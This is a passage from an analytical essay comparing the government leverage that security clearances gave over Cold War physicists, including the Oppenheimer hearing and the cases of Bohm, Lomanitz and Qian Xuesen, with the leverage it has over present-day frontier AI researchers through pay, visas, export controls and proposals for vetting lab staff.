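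The fear is a little surprising given how few people the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) turned away. Between January 1947 and the end of 1950, about 200,000 people were investigated for its program, most of them not physicists. According to the AEC, about 2,300 of these cases needed further review. About 700 people then received clearance, and the other 1,600, less than 1 percent of everyone investigated, resigned, left before a decision or were refused. But a physicist who publicly attacked the security system could reasonably have thought his own risk was higher, and even a small risk could keep him quiet if he stood to lose his whole line of work.

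Phelps and Pollard thought that public alarm over security had peaked in 1953 and 1954, the period of the Oppenheimer case, and had declined markedly by 1956. The Supreme Court had limited the security program for federal employees to people in sensitive posts. In new rules in May 1956, the AEC also promised not to reopen the case of someone it had cleared unless substantial new evidence appeared or the person's work became significantly more sensitive.

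None of this made the AEC's laboratories or machines much easier to replace. A weapons physicist who lost his clearance in 1956 would have given up nearly as much as in 1953, but he had less reason to expect to lose it for speaking out. The government therefore had less leverage over him, even though he depended on it almost as much.

### A narrower premise

The second premise is true of some physicists but not of many others. Those who designed weapons or reactors depended most on the government, because they could not do their work without a clearance and until 1954 the law allowed almost no independent employers in their field. They could still get a good job, but probably in a different kind of physics.

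Experimenters who used big accelerators were nearly as dependent, because they needed the AEC to pay for the machines. They often needed no clearance, so losing one would have hurt them badly only if the AEC's doubts about them also affected their grants or their access to its laboratories.

Theorists had more freedom, because a professor could do much of his work with a salary and a library. Theory students, such as Freistadt, were more exposed. College teachers depended mainly on their colleges, which had their own reasons to fear controversy. Industrial physicists depended on the government as much as their employers did, so one who designed microphones for radio studios had much less to fear than one who designed them for submarines.

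A more accurate version of the premise would be:

2. In the early 1950s, physicists who worked on weapons, reactors or big accelerators depended heavily on the government for clearances, money or equipment, while most theorists, teachers and industrial physicists depended on it much less.

This version still supports a contrast with AI researchers, but only for some physicists. The typical physicist of 1953 may have been a college teacher with no clearance to lose. Clearances would have given the government little more leverage over him than they give it over a programmer at a frontier lab today.

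## What losing a clearance did to physicists

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the best-known physicist to lose a clearance, kept his job. Two of his former students lost their jobs, although their teaching and research involved no secrets. A third left the country even though his university stood by him. Congressional committees, prosecutors and passport officials did more harm to these students than any clearance decision did. Physicists often faced several of these troubles at once, so it takes some care to isolate the effect of losing a clearance.

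### Oppenheimer in 1954

In June 1952 Oppenheimer left the AEC's main scientific advisory committee and became a consultant to the agency. According to *The Oppenheimer Case*, a July 1954 article in Physics Today, his latest one-year contract ran until 30 June 1954. The AEC suspended his Q clearance in December 1953. A three-man board, chaired by the university president Gordon Gray, heard four weeks of testimony and recommended, two to one, against restoring the clearance. The AEC's commissioners agreed on 29 June 1954, one day before the contract ran out.

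The AEC could have excluded Oppenheimer without a hearing by no longer consulting him and letting his contract lapse. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, gave him a chance to surrender his clearance quietly, but Oppenheimer refused because he thought that would mean agreeing that he was unfit to serve. A formal decision also excluded him more completely, since other agencies could no longer ask his advice on nuclear weapons. The hearing alone therefore doesn't prove that officials meant to punish him. The publicity is harder to explain as a way of excluding him, because he would have lost his access to secrets without it. In mid-June the AEC released a 992-page transcript that covered his friendships, his politics and his lies to security officers.

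The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) denied Oppenheimer clearance because of "fundamental defects" in his character and associations with Communists that it judged went well beyond what was prudent. It did not find him disloyal. It listed six examples of his untruthfulness, the most serious from 1943, when he gave a security officer a made-up account of a Soviet attempt to get information about the atomic bomb. The commissioners also wrote that nobody judging the case had attached importance to his opinions in the 1949 debate over whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, and that he was entitled to those opinions.

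The Gray board's report makes this hard to accept in full. One of its four reasons was that Oppenheimer's conduct in the hydrogen bomb program was "sufficiently disturbing" to raise doubts about using him in future defence work. The board rejected the charge that he had openly opposed the bomb after Truman ordered work on it in January 1950, but complained that he had not shown the enthusiasm it expected from the government's chief atomic adviser. One of the commissioners' six examples also came from the 1949 debate over the bomb. Oppenheimer had called his committee "surprisingly unanimous" against it, although an absent member, Glenn Seaborg, had written to him leaning in favour. The commissioners could reply that they objected to what he said under oath about the debate, not to the side he took.

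Most of the damaging information about J. Robert Oppenheimer was old, and officials had cleared him before despite knowing much of it. The security rules had become stricter since then, but he had also made enemies over the hydrogen bomb. Some officials probably wanted to punish him for his advice, and others would probably have denied him clearance anyway for lying to a security officer. In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the decision to revoke his clearance, calling the process flawed.

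William Thomas, a historian at the American Institute of Physics (AIP), argues in AIP's *History Newsletter* (2025) that the stakes for Oppenheimer were "relatively low" because he still had his main job, as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Oppenheimer did keep his salary, but he lost his influence over nuclear policy, which no university or institute could give back. In the loss formula used earlier, the gap between his position and his outside option was therefore large.

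Oppenheimer seems to have guarded his influence. A writer in The New York Review of Books says he enjoyed power and did not contest attacks on other scientists' political reliability because he did not want to risk his access. If this is right, the government had leverage over him for years before it revoked his clearance. But he had other reasons to be afraid. Congress could expose his past whether or not he had a clearance, and his brother Frank, also a physicist, lost a university post in 1949 over his own Communist past.

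### Three former students

Ross Lomanitz worked on separating uranium isotopes at Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory for part of the war. In late July 1943 the laboratory's head, Ernest Lawrence, offered him a bigger role. A day or two later, Lomanitz learned that the Army would draft him in ten days. He told the historian Shawn Mullet (*Interview of G. Rossi Lomanitz*, 2001) that Lawrence and Oppenheimer both tried to keep him and that his local draft board took his side. He said Berkeley's mathematics department and a radar-tube manufacturer each offered him war work that would have kept him out of the Army, then withdrew the offer almost at once. Lomanitz assumed that security officials had spoken to them. The Army inducted him that September.

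Security officials used conscription to remove Lomanitz from a secret project. Conscription is the clearest case of a government making people work, but here it kept a physicist away from the laboratory that wanted him. If Lomanitz was right about the withdrawn offers, officials also blocked him from jobs that didn't require a clearance.

Many years later he came across a 1943 letter in which someone in the bomb project or military intelligence asked that about ten people, including him, be kept off a national roster of scientists available for technical jobs. That would be a clear case of spillover harm, inflicted on purpose by the people who had excluded him. His career still continued after the war. He went back to graduate school, first at Berkeley and then at Cornell, and found a teaching post at Fisk University, a black university in Nashville.

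Lomanitz lost his post at Fisk University after a congressional hearing. In 1949 the House Un-American Activities Committee (HUAC), which investigated alleged Communists, questioned him about his Berkeley friends. He invoked the Fifth Amendment, the constitutional right not to testify against oneself. Fisk's trustees had already signed his contract for the next year, but the university's president would not release it and offered to employ him day by day. Lomanitz left and finished his doctorate at Cornell in 1950, but he could not find work in physics. He carried burlap bags for about 75 cents an hour, then spent two and a half years repairing railroad track. One employer was happy with his work as a shipping clerk but dismissed him after a visit from the FBI. A judge acquitted him of contempt of Congress in 1951, but he did not teach again until 1960.

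He was recalling these events in old age, fifty years later, and could only guess who had telephoned whom, but the order of events is clear enough. He lost a job and about two years of his career through his exclusion from secret work in 1943, and ten years through the hearing in 1949.

The lack of a clearance alone could keep a physicist from using his own work. According to the encyclopedia entry *Bohm, David Joseph*, officials classified the calculations in David Bohm's Berkeley dissertation in 1943 because they were useful for weapons. Bohm had no clearance for them, so he could neither consult his work nor defend it. Berkeley gave him the doctorate after Oppenheimer vouched for the dissertation.

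By 1949 Bohm was an assistant professor at Princeton. *Rally ’Round the Cannon* (Lange 2025) recounts that when HUAC called him, the university stated that none of his work was secret and that its physics department had done no secret work since 1946. Bohm invoked the Fifth Amendment. After a grand jury indicted him for contempt in December 1950, Princeton suspended him with pay. The editor of the Princeton Alumni Weekly assured a reader that this was the regular procedure for anyone under indictment and had nothing to do with Communist beliefs. But when a judge acquitted Bohm, Princeton reinstated him only until his contract ran out in 1951. Politics is the likelier explanation, since Einstein and several leading Princeton physicists vouched for his ability, though universities often let junior contracts end.

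Bohm moved to Brazil. Less than a month after he arrived, a US consular official took his passport, according to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. This kept him from international conferences where he could have defended the new account of quantum mechanics he published in 1952. For a theorist with a controversial idea, that was probably worse than losing access to secret files. He later worked in Israel and England, and ended his career as a professor in London.

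Bernard Peters, who studied cosmic rays at the University of Rochester, had his employer's support. AIP's *Oppenheimer–Condon–Peters* (2025) describes how Oppenheimer told HUAC in a closed session in June 1949 that Peters had been a Communist in Germany. Someone leaked this to a local newspaper. Rochester's president, Alan Valentine, a conservative, challenged Oppenheimer to produce evidence or retract, and threatened to sue. Oppenheimer published a letter vouching for Peters's loyalty, and the university soon promoted Peters. But the State Department kept making it difficult for Peters to travel abroad, which his research required. In 1951 he took a post in India, and he later moved to Denmark.

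Unlike Lomanitz and Bohm, Peters answered HUAC's question and denied that he had ever belonged to the party, so he faced no indictment. That difference may also have mattered, but Valentine's stand was still unusual and probably saved Peters's job.

Oppenheimer's letter trying to repair the damage his testimony had done to Peters weakened his own case in 1954. The physicist Edward Condon and others had urged him to write it, and the Gray board took this as a sign that people could pressure him. The Atomic Energy Commission cited the letter as an example of bad character because it contradicted his testimony. Oppenheimer said the real pressure had come from friends, who wrote with regret that Peters was suffering because of what he had said. Any physicist who read the decision could see that trying to repair the damage to a colleague might later count against him.

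Losing a post over politics did not always end a career. In 1950 the University of California fired 31 employees who refused an anti-Communist oath. One of them, the theorist Gian-Carlo Wick, later headed the theory group at Brookhaven, an AEC-funded laboratory. Jack Steinberger, who resigned from Berkeley over the oath, later won a Nobel Prize, as AIP notes. Employers could see these men as having stood on principle, but newspapers had linked Lomanitz and Bohm to atomic spying, and an acquittal on contempt charges did not address that suspicion.

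### Qian Xuesen

The government probably did itself the most harm when it excluded Qian Xuesen (then spelled Tsien Hsue-shen in the United States). He was a rocket scientist, not a physicist, and his clearance came from the military, not the AEC. Qian was born in China, came to the United States as a student, and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1945 he went to Germany with an American team to question German rocket engineers.

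In June 1950 the Army withdrew Qian Xuesen's clearance because of an allegation, which he denied, that he had belonged to a Communist group in Pasadena in the 1930s. He was still a professor at the California Institute of Technology and could have continued with unclassified research, but he decided to return to China.

Customs officers seized Qian Xuesen's luggage, and immigration officers locked him up for about two weeks. Immigration officials ordered his deportation as a Communist, while other officials refused to let him leave because of what he knew about rockets. He lived under restrictions in Los Angeles for five years, teaching and writing a textbook on control theory. The United States let him leave in 1955, during talks with China about Americans held there. He later helped lead China's missile program.

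Qian's university position was secure, so losing his clearance cost him little money, but he evidently minded it a great deal. The government could exclude and even confine him, but it could not make him provide missile designs, and from June 1950 it forbade him to provide any.

It is hard to say how much the United States lost when Qian Xuesen left. China, which had early help from Soviet engineers, would presumably have built missiles without him, and he might have gone home eventually anyway. Officials who believed the allegation against him could argue that leaving him in secret work was the greater risk. But Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had fought to keep him in the country, later called the affair the stupidest thing the United States had ever done.

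### How many people lost out

Kaiser (2007), in *"Atomic Secrets," Physicists, and the Cold War*, counts more than a dozen cases against theoretical physicists between 1948 and 1954, all of whom had some connection to Oppenheimer. The cases include congressional hearings and prosecutions, so fewer of the physicists lost a clearance. Theorists with no ties to Berkeley were presumably much safer, though they may not have felt safer.

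Few clearance cases ended in a formal refusal. The AEC's Santa Fe office, which oversaw Los Alamos, handled about 700 cases involving seriously damaging information about a person in the three years to mid-1953. Only 56 reached a formal hearing. By then the AEC had decided 28 of those in the person's favour and 18 against, while 2 had been cancelled and 8 were still open.

Many people lost their chance at a clearance without a formal denial. On one overseas construction job for the AEC, officials formally denied clearance to 22 men, while 367 others missed out because damaging information turned up before they left the United States. The federal loyalty program as a whole shows a similar pattern. Wulf reports that loyalty boards received 26,236 cases between 1947 and 1953. The government removed or refused 560 people on loyalty grounds, but it dropped 6,828 cases because the applicants withdrew.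 Some of those applicants must have found better jobs or grown tired of waiting, while others may have withdrawn to avoid a finding against them. The formal refusals therefore understate how many people the system kept out, but adding all the withdrawals would overstate it.

The AEC's procedure could also keep cases out of the record. Robert Vought, a physicist, got a hearing in 1948 even though he had already accepted a job elsewhere. In February 1949 the AEC's security director wrote that employing him on secret work would not have been dangerous. The AEC would have treated such a case as moot in later years, according to Wang's *A State of Rumor* (2016). A physicist in Vought's position would then have moved to his new job with the suspicion unanswered and no refusal on record.

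### Physicists who kept quiet

These figures leave out physicists who said nothing in order to keep a clearance. In June 1954 the council of the American Physical Society warned that the Gray board's reasoning would produce more of them. The council argued that if an adviser could later lose his position for giving sound advice, he might give politically safe advice instead. The prediction is plausible, but the council offered no examples. Phelps and Pollard's later account of colleagues who hesitated to speak about security policy is better evidence.

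Some scientists who needed clearances still defended Oppenheimer. Of the 38 witnesses at his hearing, apart from him and his wife, 30 did not consider him a bad security risk, 5 did, and 3 did not face the question. His defenders included the director of Los Alamos and the chairman of the AEC's advisory committee. *The Oppenheimer Case* also reports that most of the scientific staff at Los Alamos publicly supported him. These people spoke up at the height of the alarm over security, although they depended on their clearances more than almost any other physicists in the country.

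The scientists who joined the Los Alamos protest were probably protected by their numbers. The AEC could hardly dismiss most of its weapons scientists, so each of them ran very little risk. A physicist who wrote alone to a newspaper had no such protection. Praising a colleague's character was also safer than attacking the weapons program. The protest shows that the threat of losing a clearance had limits, but it is weak evidence about the risk to a lone critic of policy.

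A better measure would have to separate fear from other reasons for silence. A physicist who never criticised the hydrogen bomb may have approved of it, had no interest in politics, or been more afraid of his colleagues than of the AEC. Edward Teller, the bomb's leading advocate, lost many of his friends after he testified against Oppenheimer.

Physicists who disliked nuclear weapons were less likely to take jobs that required a clearance, so those with clearances might have signed fewer petitions than those without even if they had no fear of losing them. Comparing the same people before and after 1954 would help, but public alarm over Communism was also changing in those years. Later recollections are also biased, since fear is a more flattering explanation for silence than indifference.

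It is fairly safe to say that the threat of losing a clearance silenced some physicists on some subjects, but nobody can say how many. The most convincing evidence would be a private letter or diary from the time in which a physicist wrote that he was holding back a particular opinion to protect his clearance. A few such documents would prove that this happened, but they could not show how common it was.

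### Recruiting for the hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb program is a good test of whether the government compelled physicists to work, because in 1950 it badly wanted them to do work that many of them disliked. Truman announced on 31 January that the AEC would go ahead with the bomb. Los Alamos was short of theorists, and its director, Norris Bradbury, put the laboratory on a six-day week. Teller did much of the recruiting. In an article that March, he told physicists that they had been on a honeymoon with mesons and that it was time to return to the weapons laboratories.

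Hans Bethe was the recruit Teller wanted most for work on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe had run the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war and was now a professor at Cornell. When Teller approached him in the autumn of 1949, he hesitated, then declined after talking with friends about what a war fought with hydrogen bombs would leave behind. In February 1950 he and eleven other physicists publicly urged the United States to promise never to use the weapon first. He also criticised it in Scientific American. The AEC objected to technical details in his article and made the magazine destroy about 3,000 copies. Bethe still kept his clearance. Los Alamos hoped to recruit him, and revoking it would have made that impossible.

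Others were easier to persuade. Enrico Fermi had condemned the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds in 1949, but he helped with the calculations at Los Alamos in the summer of 1950, after the President had decided to pursue it. John Wheeler cut short a stay in Paris to join the program and later set up a branch of it at Princeton. He had trouble attracting established physicists and relied heavily on recent students.

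The outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 changed Bethe's mind about taking part. He began consulting on the bomb, partly hoping to prove that nobody could build one. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked workable. Bethe reasoned that the Soviet Union could find it too, and he spent much of 1952 at Los Alamos. The design also won over some of the bomb's opponents on technical grounds. Oppenheimer told the Gray board that it was so "technically sweet" that one could no longer argue about whether to pursue it.

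As far as the published record shows, no official threatened to withdraw the clearance of a physicist who refused to work on the bomb. The threat would have been weak against a professor who was already turning down secret work. The charges against Oppenheimer also suggest that recruitment depended on persuasion. One alleged that he had talked other outstanding scientists out of working on the bomb. The Gray board dismissed that charge but held that he had influenced other scientists by not telling them he had dropped his opposition. Officials would hardly have worried about his influence if they could have made reluctant physicists work by threatening their clearances.

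The board came closest to demanding something like work when it faulted Oppenheimer for lacking enthusiasm. The Physical Society's council said this required "subservience to an official viewpoint". But the board reported in May 1954, a year and a half after the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb, so its criticism can't have helped to recruit anyone in 1950 and could at most have led later advisers to sound more enthusiastic.

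The position of physicists already employed at Los Alamos is less clear. When Bradbury shifted more of the laboratory onto the hydrogen bomb, a staff member who objected had to go along with it, ask for other work or resign. Someone who wanted to stay in cleared work had much more to lose by refusing than Bethe did. A supervisor could have pressed such a person privately, without mentioning clearances or leaving a record. If fear of losing a clearance brought anyone into the program, it was probably someone in this position.

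## What AI researchers can earn and do without a clearance

The third premise is that most AI researchers need neither cleared work nor the agencies that provide it. If so, losing a clearance should do them little harm, as long as private employers offer work that is about as good. Private employers do at least pay much more.

### Ordinary pay at the frontier labs

OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million each in stock awards in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Fortune (2026) repeated. They also received salaries and bonuses.

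OpenAI's British subsidiary gave its 110 employees £87 million in pay and £168 million in shares in 2025, or about £2.3 million each. These figures come from the subsidiary's accounts, as reported in IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian story. The average, which had doubled in a year, includes sales, marketing and government affairs staff as well as researchers, who got the biggest packages. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts Anthropic's staff costs at more than $100,000 per person per month.

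These are averages, and a few huge packages can pull them far above the median. About two thirds of the London total was in shares, which employees can't always sell, but the cash alone came to roughly £790,000 per person.

The main federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000 a year, though a few special schemes allow more. OpenAI's average stock award is more than seven times that. Among physicists in 1951, median pay was only 11 percent higher in industry than in government. The modern comparison is less direct because it sets an average against a ceiling rather than comparing two medians, but the gap would remain even after a very large correction.

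An AI researcher who leaves a classified project can usually go on doing AI research, and that protects her from pressure over her clearance more than the salary does. Money alone would not protect her, since nuclear physicists could also earn more by changing fields.

### The very large offers

In July 2025 the press reported that Meta was offering top researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million to join its new superintelligence lab. According to the Chinese commentator 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, the people involved disagreed about what that figure meant. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that Meta was making offers. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed them and called them quite cheap compared with the value such people create. Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined different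 kinds of pay. CTech reported that OpenAI paid some of its own researchers and engineers one-time bonuses that summer, in some cases worth several million dollars each.

Very few people get offers like these. At Chinese labs, for example, pay drops steeply below the top. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* reports that a few people on each company's model team get packages of 100 million yuan (about $15 million) or more. A headhunter estimated that 10 to 20 people at each large company get more than 10 million yuan. Ordinary algorithm researchers, the largest group apart from interns, get 2 to 3 million yuan (about $300,000 to $450,000).

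If American pay is distributed like Chinese pay, very few researchers earn the amounts reported in headlines. But the third premise doesn't depend on those few, because even an ordinary Chinese pay package exceeds the maximum on the main American federal pay scale.

宁 also argues that the highest pay depends more on the position than on the person. A lab bases its offer on what it would lose if a rival hired the researcher, so offers fall once another skill becomes the bottleneck or the lab runs short of cash. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend over $700 billion on data centers and chips in 2026, and Amazon's share is about to exceed the cash its operations bring in. Pay that depends on such spending could drop quickly, but OpenAI's average stock award would still be worth more than a top federal salary if it fell by four fifths.

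### Where the research happens

Stanford University's annual *AI Index* found that 71 percent of new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities went into industry in 2022. In 1953, by contrast, about 65 percent of new PhDs in the branches of physics related to atomic energy went to the AEC's programs or the national laboratories.

Companies also own the equipment. The 2025 *AI Index* credited them with nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models released in 2024. A researcher training a large model today needs a company to pay for the computing, whereas an experimenter in 1953 often needed the AEC to pay for an accelerator.

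It is harder to say how many posts at the labs require a clearance, but the labs' hiring gives some indication. Foreigners can't normally hold a clearance, so the jobs they do almost never require one. JBizNews' *Anthropic Faces Pentagon Scrutiny Over Foreign Workforce Risks* quotes a court filing in which the Pentagon noted that "a large number of foreign nationals" work on Anthropic's language models, the company's main business. The Pentagon meant this as a criticism, but it also implies that much of the central work at a frontier lab is done without a clearance.

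Some lab employees would lose more than others without a clearance. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda for protecting AI systems, based on interviews with more than 20 people in industry, government and research. It proposes, among other things, that the government share classified threat intelligence with the labs. A security engineer who relied on such briefings to keep foreign spies out of her company's systems would do her job worse without a clearance, and she might be moved off it. She is closer to the Cold War physicist's position than a colleague who trains models is.

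People at the labs say things that could hurt them. In September 2026 a researcher quit Anthropic, warning that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives". A colleague then put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10 percent, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. Both were criticising their own industry, so the episode is only weak evidence of how freely they would criticise the government. Still, neither seems to have needed an official's goodwill to stay in the field, unlike the physicists who hesitated to discuss security policy in the 1950s.

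### Researchers who cannot hold a clearance

Many researchers at American labs are outside the clearance system. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that as of July 2023 roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It adds that the labs don't publish their own numbers. The 70 percent figure overstates the share who can't get a clearance, because it includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans who studied abroad. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of researchers with papers at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had taken their first degree in China, but that count covers people working anywhere in the world.

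Foreign researchers have no clearance to lose, but the government can cut off their access to AI models all at once. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. Just Security notes that this settled the matter only for those two models.

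The legal basis was export control. The deemed-export rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in California as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule treats permanent residents like citizens, so an engineer with a green card may work with technology that a colleague on a temporary visa may not, although neither can normally get a clearance.

Excluding foreigners this way is fast, and officials don't have to judge anyone individually. A physicist who lost a Q clearance at least faced allegations about himself, whereas Anthropic's foreign employees faced none that they could deny or explain.

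Such an order is also a poor way to silence people, because it applies to every foreign employee, whatever they have said. In the earlier model, a threat deters someone from speaking out only if doing so raises their risk, and here it doesn't. An official who wanted to quiet one foreign researcher would need something aimed at that person.

A visa gives much stronger leverage than a clearance. Someone on an H-1B, a common work visa for skilled foreigners, usually has no more than 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. A person who loses a visa can therefore lose their home as well as their work. This harm is closer to what passport officials did to David Bohm than to what the Atomic Energy Commission did to Oppenheimer, and a foreign researcher could reasonably fear it more than a citizen fears losing a clearance.

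CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) describes visa limits, security reviews and scrutiny of travel as new sources of uncertainty about where researchers can live and work. An analyst CNA interviewed expected elite researchers to keep moving between countries, but students and mid-career engineers to find it harder. If that is right, visas give the government the least leverage over elite researchers, the people it would most like to influence.

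Excluding foreigners can also help rivals. FAS, which fought the fellowship checks of 1949, argues that scientists who lose federal grants on security grounds still have their ideas and now have a reason to take them elsewhere. If the government also revokes their visas, FAS argues, a hostile country is more likely to end up with both the scientist and the idea. Qian Xuesen's return to China is a precedent, though most rejected applicants presumably look for another grant.

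### Proposals for vetting foreign staff

In January 2026, eleven senators urged the Energy Secretary to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, citing competition with China over AI, according to New Kerala's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* (2026). Officials had also considered barring foreign employees of private labs from frontier models. The Information reported that industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June.

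The debate intensified in October, when the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI who had allegedly planted a recording device in the company's headquarters. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that he had a green card and had lived in the United States for more than a decade. It also reports that in April a senior member of OpenAI's national security team had called for a faster path to citizenship for foreign hires.

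Faster citizenship would free immigrant researchers from worrying about their visas, and the threat of losing a visa is probably stronger than the threat of losing a clearance. But it would also allow them to hold clearances, which officials could then threaten to revoke.

Just Security proposes a middle course based on how defence contractors and chip manufacturers already work. Each lab would write a technology control plan setting out who may handle controlled technology and on what conditions. Most employees would face only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. Employees who query unreleased models, or test whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, would also answer questions about travel, money and continuing contacts in certain countries. The few who could copy a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned)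 or switch off its safeguards would go through something close to a clearance investigation.

Labs would also log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can generate controlled information that isn't in any file. Even so, labs would probably have to keep Chinese citizens off some weapons-related tests, because the rules on military technology call for refusing them licences.

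It is unclear how well these checks would work. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) considers a secret government AI project modelled on the wartime bomb project, and suggests that investigators might be unable to finish background checks on a large share of its preferred recruits, since by some counts nearly half of top researchers come from China. Sella Nevo, a security researcher at RAND, told the magazine that most work at the labs doesn't require direct access to the best model's weights, which suggests that the strictest checks could be limited to small groups. Gekker and colleagues also include vetting adapted to AI in their agenda, but their experts did not rate it among the ten most important items.

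Labs would find parts of vetting awkward to do on their own. California law gives job candidates the right to learn about some outside investigations and request the results, and a specialist in economic espionage told the Senate that these rights can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. A June 2026 presidential memorandum lists help with vetting among the ways agencies may assist AI companies. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation.

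That would solve the lab's problem but leave the employee worse off. She could lose access to the models she works on because of an official's secret advice, without the written explanation and appeal panel that a clearance holder normally gets.

### The government's side of the bargain

Threats also work badly when the government is asking for help. Most of the experts it would need in an AI emergency work outside government, and LawAI found that it can offer them only poor terms, even aside from slow hiring and limited salaries.

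Stock may be the biggest financial obstacle to government service. Conflict-of-interest rules can make it hard for someone with stock in an AI company to advise an agency about AI, and selling the stock for a few months' service is unattractive. An OpenAI employee with an average stock award might lose far more by selling than by taking the lower government salary. Limits on what people may do after leaving government could also interfere with their later work.

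Each of the main hiring routes has a drawback. One law lets agencies borrow outside staff and share the cost with their employers, but it excludes for-profit companies, including the frontier labs. Agencies can appoint people from those companies as consultants, but consultants may not do work that regular employees already do. A third route allows a wider range of work but doesn't let agencies share the cost.

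LawAI reports that a Top Secret clearance with access to the most tightly held intelligence takes at least six months to get, and often a year or more. Interim clearances can save several months, though some agencies restrict them so heavily that the holder can do little useful work. Employees who move between agencies may wait weeks or months for the new agency to accept their valid clearance. Past drug use, which is more common in Silicon Valley than in most places, can disqualify candidates or discourage them from applying.

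The labs might not cooperate either. A crisis serious enough for the government to need their researchers would probably disrupt the labs too, and they would want to keep their best people. Agencies could also compete for the same experts, and their hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to choose well.

LawAI's most ambitious remedy is a national reserve corps, whose members would get clearances in advance, train together regularly and keep their ordinary jobs until an emergency. A smaller scheme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, has already started. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* announced it in 2026 for people considering security work in government.

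A reserve corps would give more AI researchers a clearance to lose, but most would have little reason to fear losing it because they would earn their living elsewhere. Some would value the chance to serve in an emergency, and an official could exploit that. But dismissing reservists for awkward opinions would leave the corps with fewer experts in the crisis it exists for.

Bringing researchers into a full-time secret project would be even harder. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would "go work at a startup" instead. Physicists moved to remote New Mexico during the war, but they had fewer private offers, and many believed they were racing Nazi Germany. An AI emergency might inspire a similar sense of duty, but fear of losing a clearance is unlikely to.

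### How easily can a researcher move?

A startup is a good alternative for someone who wants money or independence, but less so for someone who wants to train the most capable models, because few companies can afford the computing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. In China, a headhunter told 智能涌现 that only about 200 people could lead the training of a large model from scratch, since only a few companies have enough chips and data for people to gain that experience.

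If every frontier lab refused to hire a researcher, she could still earn a good living but would have to give up the work she trained for, much like a reactor physicist who moved into optics.

Shares make changing jobs more expensive. Technology companies usually grant them in stages, a process called vesting, and an employee who leaves early gives up whatever has not vested. Even vested shares in a private company may be difficult to sell. Anthropic applied to list its shares in October 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that they had no public market before. 宁 warns that ordinary employees can end up with worthless options when a bigger company hires a startup's leaders without buying the startup.

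Competition has weakened this tie a little. While Meta was trying to recruit OpenAI's staff, OpenAI dropped its rule that new employees wait six months before any shares vested, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee*.

Researchers do change employers. By one count that 宁 cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. The same data put the median tenure of researchers at only 0.8 years, apparently at Anthropic, where the research staff grew by about 150 percent. The tenure figure is weaker evidence of turnover than it seems. If a staff grows by 150 percent in one year, at least 60 percent of its members have been there for less than a year, so the median would be short even if nobody had left.

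None of these ties gives officials direct leverage over a researcher. A researcher who loses her clearance keeps her unvested shares unless her employer dismisses her. The shares do give the employer more leverage over her, so officials who can put pressure on the employer may gain indirect leverage.

### If AI does more of the research

Researchers are in a strong position partly because they are scarce, and that scarcity may not last. AI now writes most of the leading labs' code and does a growing share of their research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

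In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured how quickly they were improving. It defined the length of a task as the time a skilled person takes to do it, then found the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The tasks were mostly in software. For the best model in March 2025, that length was about an hour, and the figure for the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

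Most of METR's tasks had answers that a computer could check. Judgment about what is worth trying is harder to test, and AI may take longer to master it. If so, engineers who carry out well-defined work will lose their bargaining power first. People who are good at choosing what to try could gain some for a while, since each can direct far more work than before. Even at the pace METR measured, that advantage may not last many years.

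Automation could strengthen clearance leverage by making researchers easier to replace, but lower pay alone would not. Suppose automation halves the value of both a researcher's present job and her outside option, from 310 and 300 to 155 and 150. She would then lose 5 instead of 10 by giving up cleared work. But leaving under suspicion could harm her more. A lab that badly needs a researcher will put up with an official's displeasure to keep her, but one that could replace her with a model may let her go, and other labs may have no vacancy. If that raises the spillover harm from 5 to 100, her total loss rises from 15 to 105. With an even chance of losing her clearance, she would now keep quiet about something she valued saying at 20.

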